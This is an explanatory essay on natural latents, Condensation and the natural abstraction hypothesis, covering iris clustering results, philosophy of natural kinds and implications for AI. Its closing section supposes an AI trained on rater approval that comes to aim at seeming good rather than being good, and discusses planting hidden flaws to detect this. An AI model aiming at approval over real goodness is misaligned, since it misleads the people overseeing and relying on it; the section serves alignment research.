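In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried the idea on real data in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. They used a small, well-known dataset that gives the length and width of the petals and sepals of about 150 irises. They ran a standard program that sorted the flowers into clusters without being told any names. They ran it twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob.

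The latent variable here is the label of the cluster a flower belongs to, and the observables are the flower's four measurements. The program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so the mediation error is zero whether or not real irises fit that assumption. For redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell use a weaker condition than the one in the proof above. The program must be able to estimate the label from any three of the measurements, rather than from any one. The table shows how many bits of information about the label each run loses.

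| Measurement ignored | First run ("Alice") | Second run ("Bob") |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

By their figures, these losses add up to 0.168 bits for Alice and 0.246 for Bob. Some flowers lie between clusters, so each run also leaves 0.099 bits of uncertainty about the label even with all four measurements. The theorem for this case gives an upper limit on how uncertain each label can be to somebody who knows the other:

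Alice's label given Bob's: 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits

Bob's label given Alice's: 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits

Wentworth and Lorell directly measured how much uncertainty about one run's label remains once the other's is known, and found 0.222 bits in both directions. Without knowing either label, the uncertainty about each is about 1.57 bits, so knowing one removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the other. Roughly the same uncertainty would remain between two sets of three equally common labels that disagreed on about 3% of flowers, chosen at random.

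The measured figure is below both limits, but this doesn't confirm the theorem, because the limits strictly apply only if both runs make the same predictions about new flowers. The runs' predictions differed somewhat, and Wentworth and Lorell had no way to account for the difference. The test was also easy, because Alice and Bob were the same program, run on the same measurements of the same flowers.

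Clusters that meet the two conditions hardly overlap, so Alice and Bob can each learn the names from one named flower per cluster. They will then apply the names in the same way to nearly all new flowers. But a learner that also had categories for all irises and all flowers would need more than one example, like the child who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep".

### When predictions differ slightly

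No two people have had the same experiences, so they can't be expected to make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell show in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that nearly the same predictions don't always lead to nearly the same natural latents, so near agreement alone doesn't guarantee shared concepts.

Their example is a channel that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out another million bits, X₂. X₂ is a copy of X₁ if the channel works, and random and unrelated to X₁ if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of only 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

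Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence it would take to turn one view into the other. That is small beside a million-bit message. Yet for Alice the whole message is a natural latent, since either end of the channel reveals it, while for Bob the natural latent is empty, since in his model the two ends have almost nothing in common. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but they differ by a million bits.

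*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests several ways to address the problem. Researchers could measure closeness differently, since Alice's and Bob's views don't seem close in any ordinary sense. They could assume one true distribution that both agents are trying to learn. Or they could accept only natural latents that survive small changes of view. For the last option, Wentworth and Lorell build a latent variable by redrawing each part at random from what the other parts make likely. In a later addition, they prove that latents built this way stay close when the predictions are close, but their bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, and they call it mediocre.

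Readers questioned whether the example is a problem. One pointed out that a short report of a decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a whole system, so perhaps a few bits of evidence should be able to change which concepts are natural. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two theories of the channel separate, each with its own concepts, instead of looking for one latent variable that covers both.

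The example seems less worrying for toddlers than for the theory. If the channel is either working or permanently broken, Bob will change his mind after about 60 matching bits, because each match doubles the odds that it works. Children who watch similar kitchens for a year get far more evidence than that about cups and apples. This is a reason to expect them to agree, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Wentworth and Lorell later wrote in *Interoperable High Level Structures* that their best answer was to switch to a version of the theory based on description lengths instead of probabilities, which doesn't seem to have an analogous problem.

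### Parts and features

Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe into the same parts. Suppose two photographs show the same car against different backgrounds. If Alice treats each photograph as one part, the car's colour is a natural latent, because either photograph reveals it and nothing else links them. If Bob treats the colour as one part and the two backgrounds together as the other, his parts are unrelated, so he needs no latent variable to connect them. He has the same information as Alice and makes the same predictions, but colour is a natural latent only for her.

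Wentworth replies that he is usually willing to assume that minds converge on which things are near each other in space and time. Each part can then be the state of one small region at one moment. Minds can represent these parts differently as long as they divide the world into the same ones. The assumption about space and time is reasonable for people and dogs, which move through the same rooms. It is less obviously reasonable for a network trained only on text, whose input is a sequence of words rather than places and moments.

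Agreement on clusters may also depend on agreement on features. Both runs on the irises used petal and sepal measurements, and a run using scent and stem height might have found different clusters. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would need some agreement about features too, and that this agreement would need the same kind of explanation, and so on down to space and time. They haven't worked this out for the clustering of everyday objects, and they describe the choice of features as probably the biggest gap in their model.

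Wentworth also replies that agents can learn the same category from different features. A dog is recognisable by its face, fur, bark or genome, so a learner that used almost any broad selection of these would find much the same cluster. This argument suits categories whose members share many features, and it fits the evidence that people who differ in many ways still agree about dogs. It works less well for odd cases, such as a crab apple or a wax apple.

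### Information that only the whole contains

Redundancy requires that a single part reveal the latent variable, but some facts can't be learned from any single part. For example, seeing one of two random bits gives no information about whether they match, while seeing both settles it. A reader raised the same objection to Wentworth, arguing that one atom of a dog could just as well belong to a cat, so "this is a dog" is not redundant over the animal's atoms.

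The weaker condition from the iris example requires too little. The dog need only remain recognisable with one atom missing, but a person could still recognise it with most of it hidden. Wentworth agreed that neither condition fits and called this an open topic in his research. He would like a condition in between, for example that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to identify the dog.

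A simple version of this fails because a message can be scattered across many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it but no single one contains any of it. This requires each variable to be enormous, so Wentworth hopes that limiting their size would rescue the result. Using larger parts of an animal already avoids some of the trouble, since a paw or an ear reveals much more than an atom does.

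### Words that don't name objects

Wentworth and Lorell sketch a richer model for words like "teacup" in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. A rigid cup keeps the same shape, so any moment reveals it. If the cup moves randomly for long enough, its shape is also the only part of its early state that helps predict its state much later. The shape is therefore roughly a natural latent over time. The cup's movement is roughly a natural latent over its particles, because one particle's path, together with the shape, gives the paths of all the rest.

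An agent that watches many objects may find that their shapes and movements each form clusters. Wentworth and Lorell guess that nouns for rigid objects name clusters of shapes, as "teacup" does, and that verbs for such objects name clusters of movements, such as free fall. They call this sketch handwavy. It currently treats all the objects in a scene as having one combined shape and doesn't cover water, smoke or anything else that isn't rigid.

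In *Interoperable High Level Structures*, Wentworth and Lorell noticed that they had been using two models of nouns. In the first, the parts are the features of a single object, as with the irises. In the second, the parts are whole objects, and the natural latent consists of the general properties they share, such as those common to all mai tais. The two models aren't equivalent, so they can't both be correct and complete. Wentworth and Lorell now think that the second suits nouns and the first suits adjectives, since you can tell that a car is red from any small piece of its body.

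This does not explain what makes the redness of a car the same property as the redness of a marker. A theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* might help. Suppose an object is the car with some probability and otherwise the marker. If one latent variable is natural over the object's features whatever the probabilities are, then it is natural for the car and for the marker separately. "Red" could then be one value of a single variable that applies to both. The method assumes that the features of a car already correspond to those of a marker.

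Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to share adjectives less than nouns, because features such as colour and sweetness depend on particular senses. They mention people born blind, for whom "red" is presumably less natural. This fits the finding that blind and sighted people agreed about most of an animal's appearance but not its colour.

Other words may depend on still more of the human mind. A reader offered Wentworth a list that included "contaminate", which implies that somebody prefers things clean, and "butterfingers", which depends on an analogy. Wentworth largely accepted these two examples but was less persuaded by "behind", which he thought might require vision but not a human way of learning. An alien could still form the concept of contamination by studying people, but it might first have to learn a lot about human preferences.

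### Condensation

A single natural latent summarises what all the parts have in common. In most of the world, though, some parts also share things that others don't. Two apples from one tree, for example, have things in common that a pear from the next garden lacks. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed Condensation, a theory that attaches a separate latent variable to each set of observables. Abram Demski's review, also called *Condensation*, uses an information desk to explain the theory.

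A clerk answers visitors' questions from a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask one question or several, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to fetch as little text as possible. If two questions depend on the same fact, it is better to write that fact once, in a notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk has to fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both.

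In the mathematical version, the questions are observables X₁, X₂ and so on, and the notebook tagged with a set S of them is a latent variable Y(S). All the notebooks tagged with X₁ must together be enough to reconstruct X₁. The conditioned score for a group of questions Q is

score(Q) = sum of H( Y(S) | notebooks above S ), over every S that includes a question in Q

The notebooks above S are those with all of its tags and more. The clerk has to fetch these anyway, so Y(S) needn't repeat what they contain. The score is always at least H(X_Q), the information in the answers. The condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every group of questions.

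Suppose the questions are about three fruits, two apples from one tree and a pear from another. Every fruit's size reveals whether the summer was wet or dry, the skin of either apple reveals which of two varieties the apple tree is, and each fruit is either bruised or not. Each of these facts carries one bit of information. The table compares a shelf that files each fact under the fruits it concerns with a shelf that has one complete notebook for each fruit.

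| Question about | Information in the answer | Facts filed by what they concern | One notebook per fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Both apples | 4 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| One apple and the pear | 4 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| All three fruits | 5 bits | 5 bits | 8 bits |

The first shelf is a perfect condensation. It has one notebook about the summer that applies to all three fruits, one about the variety that applies to the apples, and a short one about each fruit's bruises. These look like concepts at different levels of generality, which the clustering model lacked.

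Eisenstat proves that if Alice's and Bob's shelves are both perfect condensations of the same observables, then for any set S, the notebooks on Alice's shelf whose tags include S together contain the same information as those on Bob's. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, the two piles nearly agree, though some information may have ended up in neighbouring notebooks.

The agreement is between piles because single notebooks can differ. Bob might fill his apple notebook with a strange fact that is true if the summer was wet and the variety red, or the summer dry and the variety green, and false otherwise. Together with the notebook on the summer, this fact gives the variety, and it takes up the same space as recording the variety directly, so Bob's score is also perfect. But if Bob attached a word to this notebook, Alice would need a phrase to translate it because she has no matching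 notebook. This is a weakness in a theory of word meaning, since children attach words to varieties of apple and not to Bob's strange fact.

Natural latents are the special case with only two levels. Suppose L is a natural latent over some observables. Put L in a notebook with every tag, and give each observable a notebook of its own. For any group of questions Q,

score(Q) = H(L) + sum of H(X_i | L) for each X_i in Q

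Mediation makes the observables independent given L, so the sum equals H(X_Q | L) and the score equals H(X_Q, L). Redundancy means that L adds nothing to what any answer already reveals, so the score equals H(X_Q), the minimum, and the condensation is perfect. If Bob has his own natural latent, he can build a shelf in the same way. No notebook has more tags than the top one, so the top pile on each shelf is one notebook. Eisenstat's theorem implies that these two notebooks contain the same information, as Wentworth and Lorell prove for two natural latents.

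Condensation has some of the same limits. Alice and Bob must start from the same observables and the same probabilities, and Demski thinks it best to treat the observables as questions that matter to the agent. A dog and its owner might then organise the same kitchen differently because different questions about it matter to them.

Information that only the whole contains causes trouble here too, because no shelf of notebooks is then ideal for every visitor. Suppose two answers are independent random bits and a third records whether they match. Each answer alone carries one bit, and all three together carry two. If the clerk keeps a notebook for each answer, serving a visitor who asks all three questions takes three bits when two would do. If the clerk drops the third notebook and works out the match from the other two, serving a visitor who asks only about the match takes two bits when one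 would do.

*Condensation* raises two further doubts about the theory as an account of thinking. The theory counts only the text that the clerk fetches, not the time spent calculating. The rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag is also hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. Without this rule, the clerk could keep a separate compressed answer for each question and never look for what the questions have in common.

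Both theories give conditions under which two learners must share concepts, but neither shows how often those conditions hold in the world. Apples and dogs may come close to meeting them, but the only real data in the examples above are the iris data, which consist of four measurements that people chose. Finding out whether a toddler's first words name natural latents would require measuring the mediation and redundancy errors for those categories in the scenes that toddlers see.

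## What shared categories would show about natural abstractions

If people, dogs and neural networks share categories such as apples and dogs, this would support some versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis much better than others. The strength of the support would depend on why these minds share them.

### Versions of the hypothesis

In this debate, an abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about something and keeps what is useful for prediction. Wentworth's hypothesis combines three claims: that the world allows short summaries of what matters far away, that human concepts are those summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn them. One of these claims can be true without the others. The world can allow a short summary that hardly anyone uses. For example, gases had temperatures long before anybody had a clear concept of temperature, which people confused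 with heat until the eighteenth century. People could also share a concept, such as luck, that summarises nothing in the world very well.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan regroup the claims into two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of redundant information, such as a gear's rotation speed, which any small patch of the gear reveals. Minds might share categories for reasons unrelated to redundancy, and the world might contain redundant information that no mind uses.

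A quantity can also be redundant without being a natural abstraction. The gear's temperature is redundant, and so is three times its speed plus twice its temperature, but nobody thinks in terms of that mixture. For Jenner and colleagues, universality therefore includes the claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, with gaps between them. It also includes the claim that a general-purpose learner can pick up any of them once it becomes relevant. For example, a person who has never seen snow would learn the concept after seeing a little of it.

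The language-learning argument is evidence only about universality. It best supports the claim about picking up abstractions, because some dogs and many networks can learn our categories from examples, though this doesn't show that they would form those categories without help. It also gives some support to the claim about gaps. If the candidate meanings for "dog" shaded into one another, as mixtures of speed and temperature do, people who had met different dogs would probably settle on noticeably different meanings. They don't seem to, but languages divide bottles and jars differently, so any gaps must be clearer among animals than among containers.

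Jenner and colleagues consider agreement among humans only weak evidence about minds in general. They suggest that psychology may be more useful for finding abstractions that aren't universal.

### Why minds might agree

Agreement supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only if it would be less likely under other explanations. To compare the structure of the world with a rival explanation, we can write

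odds after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement | structure of the world) / P(agreement | rival)

Suppose two networks both have a category of deer, and we initially think they are equally likely to have found it in the world or copied it from people. If they learned from captioned photographs, they would probably agree in either case, say with 95% probability if they found it and 90% if they copied it. Their agreement then raises the probability that they found it only slightly, from 50% to 51%. If they learned from unedited film of a forest, copying would make agreement much less likely, say 10%, and the same agreement would raise the probability that they found it to 90%.

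Minds might also agree because they have similar priors, which could come from evolution or from a network's design, or because they have similar purposes. Different observations would favour each explanation.

If minds share categories because of the structure of the world, those categories should change when that structure does. Researchers could test this by training networks of several designs, without labels, in two simulated worlds. In one world, barking animals have fur and singing animals have feathers, and in the other these pairings are swapped. Networks trained in the same world should agree on categories whatever their design, and disagree with networks trained in the other world.

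Shared priors could produce agreement even where the data contain no groups. For example, the wavelength of light varies smoothly, with no gap between yellow and green. If learners of one design all divided such a range at the same point, and learners of another design all divided it elsewhere, the agreement within each group would come from the learners' design. But priors can also reflect the world. If birds and mammals had separately evolved a tendency to group things by how they move, this would suggest that the tendency is useful in many environments.

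Researchers could test whether shared categories depend on shared purposes by keeping the learner and the data the same and changing only the goal. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) proposes a game on a six-by-six board of black and white squares, in which a player can move a cursor and flip the colour of the square it is on. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and another for a white border and a black centre. The post predicts that the first player will form concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre". This is a thought experiment, but it would be easy to run.

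Researchers could use the invented category of dogs and red chairs to test whether networks copy categories from writers. They would train one network on texts that treat dogs and red chairs as one kind of thing, and another on ordinary texts. If only the first network grouped the two, it must have got the category from the writers.

All four causes may contribute when a dog learns the word "ball". Balls roll and bounce in ways that sticks don't, dogs and people have fairly similar eyes, both enjoy playing with balls, and the owner teaches the word. The dog's success is therefore weak evidence about how much each cause contributed.

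### Natural kinds in philosophy

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether some categories are natural kinds, which follow real divisions in the world and are not just human conventions. Jenner and colleagues compare the universality hypothesis to the view that such kinds exist and that many of our categories match them. But under the hypothesis, cars can be a natural abstraction, whereas philosophers dispute whether anything people make can be a natural kind.

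In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why observations alone can't settle which categories to use. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after 2050.

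"Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date, but somebody who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise, would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that we rely on "green" because people have used it successfully in past predictions. That explanation depends on the history of a community's language, so it would not give an alien a reason to share our preference.

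Quine argued in 1969 that natural selection had fitted people's inborn sense of similarity to the world, since animals that group things in ways that lead to bad predictions tend to die before they reproduce. His explanation relies on both shared priors and the structure of the world. But he also pointed out that colour matters a lot to our sense of similarity and very little to physics. So an inborn sense of similarity may match the world only in the respects that affect survival.

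Beginning in the 1980s, Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Dogs share fur, barking and four legs because of their common ancestry and how they develop, but a dog that lacks one of these properties is still a dog. Boyd's view is close to Wentworth's picture of categories as clusters. It also helps to distinguish dogs from weeds, since no mechanism gives weeds a common set of properties and the main thing they share is that gardeners don't want them.

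In work that began in 1981, John Dupré argued that there are many equally good ways to classify living things. One of his examples was the lily family, which botanists then defined to include onions and garlic. A gardener or a cook has good reasons to classify these plants differently, and all three classifications depend on real features of the plants. If Dupré is right, minds may need similar purposes, as well as the same world, to agree on a classification. Wentworth could accept that there are many natural abstractions and that each mind uses only some of them. But the more there are, the less reason we have to expect two minds to use the same ones.

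### Whether agreement depends on similar minds

*Abstractions are not Natural* uses the board game as part of a broader argument that shared abstractions come almost entirely from similarities between the minds that share them. A machine with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue by watching a scene, though one with a colour camera might. Honeybees respond to a dance that signals where to find nectar, but people took years of study to understand the dance because they had no need to. Memory also matters, since a player of the board game with plenty of it could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares in each colour, 72 in all, and never need the concept of "top half". With that concept and "bottom half", four instructions are enough.

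On this argument, the hypothesis holds only for minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, which brings it close to the trivial claim that identical minds form identical abstractions.

In a reply under *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth accepts only one requirement for convergence, that minds interact with mostly the same environment. He thinks that minds with different senses can converge, but may need to be more capable to do so. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. Minds can also have different goals and limits, provided that general-purpose abilities are useful given those goals and limits and the minds acquire them. He says that if minds failed to converge under these conditions, it would count against the hypothesis.

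Wentworth expects weaker or more specialised minds to use only some of the natural abstractions, and expects more overlap between minds with similar senses and goals. Minds could in principle do without abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, but this might require exponentially more computation. Another reader added that if both players used the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

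Wentworth's reply answers the board game example, because the game doesn't require general-purpose abilities. But with this reply, the hypothesis is testable only if researchers can measure how general a mind's abilities are without checking whether it shares our concepts. Otherwise they could attribute any disagreement to a lack of ability. The reply also weakens the evidence from toddlers and dogs. On Wentworth's account, minds of limited ability may share concepts partly because they have similar senses and goals, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the world than agreement between highly capable minds with different senses and goals would be.

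*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between these two. Minds may converge on an abstraction when they face similar pressures, but only if they also share certain design features. For example, sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs separately evolved similar bodies because they all had to move quickly through water. But that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water, have a very different body.

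According to the post, some abstractions should be shared very widely, because every mind has limited resources and benefits from short descriptions. A complete physical description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but its position and momentum are often enough to predict where it will go. By this reasoning, aliens would probably have arithmetic and a concept of solid objects. They would probably have concepts of chairs and promises mainly if they studied people or learned from human data.

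Whether an image classifier's categories match ours can depend on how it is designed. A network may correctly label an apple in ordinary photographs, but call it a toaster after changes that people can barely see. Stanislav Fort and colleagues trained networks to give consistent answers when they saw the same picture at several resolutions. To make one of these networks mistake a cloud for a mountain, the changes had to add a dark outline and turn the white of the cloud into snow, and people could see why the result looked more like a mountain.

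The human-like category therefore depended on how the networks were built and trained, as well as on the pictures. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that objects do stay the same when we see them from further away, so any capable learner would eventually discover this. One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* thinks the pressures that matter, the need to predict well and limits on time and memory, are nearly universal. If these pressures are enough for convergence, there is little difference between convergent and natural abstractions. Fort's result suggests that they aren't always enough for present networks, but doesn't show what more capable learners would do.

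Another reader raised a problem much like Goodman's. Colours that cluster tightly when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may not do so when described by hue, saturation and lightness, so natural clusters would require a natural way of describing things. A third reader replied that information theory avoids the problem, and gave an example of dots drawn from two sources and then distorted until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the dots still includes the two sources. This reply helps when two learners use different scales for the same observation, but natural latents still depend on how a learner divides the world into parts.

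### What natural latents have and haven't achieved

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) describes two ways to study natural abstractions. One is to start with the physical world and work out which summaries suit it, and the other is to start with trained networks and work out how patterns in the data end up inside them.

His main example of starting with the world is again a gas. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer's detailed knowledge soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. This applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, unless it knows the starting conditions perfectly. The reason to use these quantities therefore doesn't depend on the design of any particular mind.

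A physicist can calculate different values for a gas's entropy depending on how finely they divide up its possible states, so some useful summaries depend on an observer's choices. Energy, volume and the number of molecules don't depend on this choice, which makes them better examples for Wentworth. But apples and dogs are not gases in equilibrium, so something else must explain why minds would need those categories.

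Wentworth considers natural latents a major step, and says that one could reasonably call them the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far. They help to identify what information a high-level description must contain, and can sometimes determine how to divide a system into components, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit. He lists several things they don't yet explain:

- how a mind should represent the information;
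- which laws connect the high-level quantities, as the gas laws connect pressure and temperature;
- how to fill in realistic fine detail from a high-level summary;
- why so many technical diagrams consist of parts joined by lines.

He says that researchers understand much less about how networks come to represent the structure of their environment. This matters most for the claim that a wide variety of minds converge. Even if a theory of the world identifies summaries that would be useful to many minds, researchers still need a theory of learning to show that those minds will find them.

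Jenner and colleagues had earlier pointed out that no theorem implied universality or showed that natural abstractions form a discrete set. They also objected that many results applied only at infinite distances. Information about a gear's speed is lost in noise by the time it reaches another galaxy, but people care about gears a few feet away. The later theorem about two learners avoids the objection about distance because it needs only two observations, but it doesn't establish universality either.

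### What would follow for AI

If networks share many of our concepts, researchers should find it easier to work out what happens inside them, because they would know roughly what to look for and might be able to apply what they learn about one network to others. Jenner and colleagues think this would help even if human values are not natural abstractions.

But two minds can have the same information without either being able to read the other's. Multiplying two large primes is easy, and the product determines which primes they were, but recovering them can be too hard for any existing computer. Jenner and colleagues make the same point with a different kind of one-way function. Natural latents guarantee that two learners have the same information, but researchers also need a translation they can carry out in practice.

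Some researchers hope shared categories would help developers direct AI systems as well as interpret them. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if a system's model of the world represents human values accurately enough, developers could build a simpler system around it that aims at those values. Wentworth similarly plans to find a suitable target among an AI's concepts and redirect the AI's search for solutions towards it. *Convergence of abstractions* adds that this approach is far from enough to build safe superintelligence.

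The plan requires the system to have a concept close enough to the human concept of "good". Some people think Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 shows that training can find such a concept. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that the model's concept may match ours in most ordinary cases but fail under strong optimisation, as the classifiers' concept of an apple did. One reader argued that human morality comes from living in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, so intelligent aliens that lived more like ants might have a different concept of goodness. Even if aliens wouldn't learn our concept, an AI has a reason to, because it needs the concept to predict what people say and do.

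A system that has the concept "good" may still aim at something else. "Seems good to people" is a different concept, and both may be natural for a system that has to predict human judgements. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions in training and is rewarded whenever human raters approve its answer. On 990 questions, the raters approve an answer exactly when it is good. On the other ten, they approve answers that only seem good. A system that aims to seem good would satisfy the raters on all 1,000 questions, while one that aims to be good would satisfy them on 990. Training would therefore slightly favour the wrong aim, even if the system understood the difference as well as any person.

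Looking inside the system might not show which concept it uses. An internal state that stands for "seems good" would match the raters' judgements in every case and what is actually good in 99% of cases. Developers would need to test the system on cases where what seems good and what is good differ. For example, they could plant hidden flaws in computer programs and check which internal state responds to the flaws and which one affects the system's choices. This test requires developers to know the right answer, so they can't construct it for flaws that nobody has noticed, where a system that only aims to seem good would be hardest to catch.
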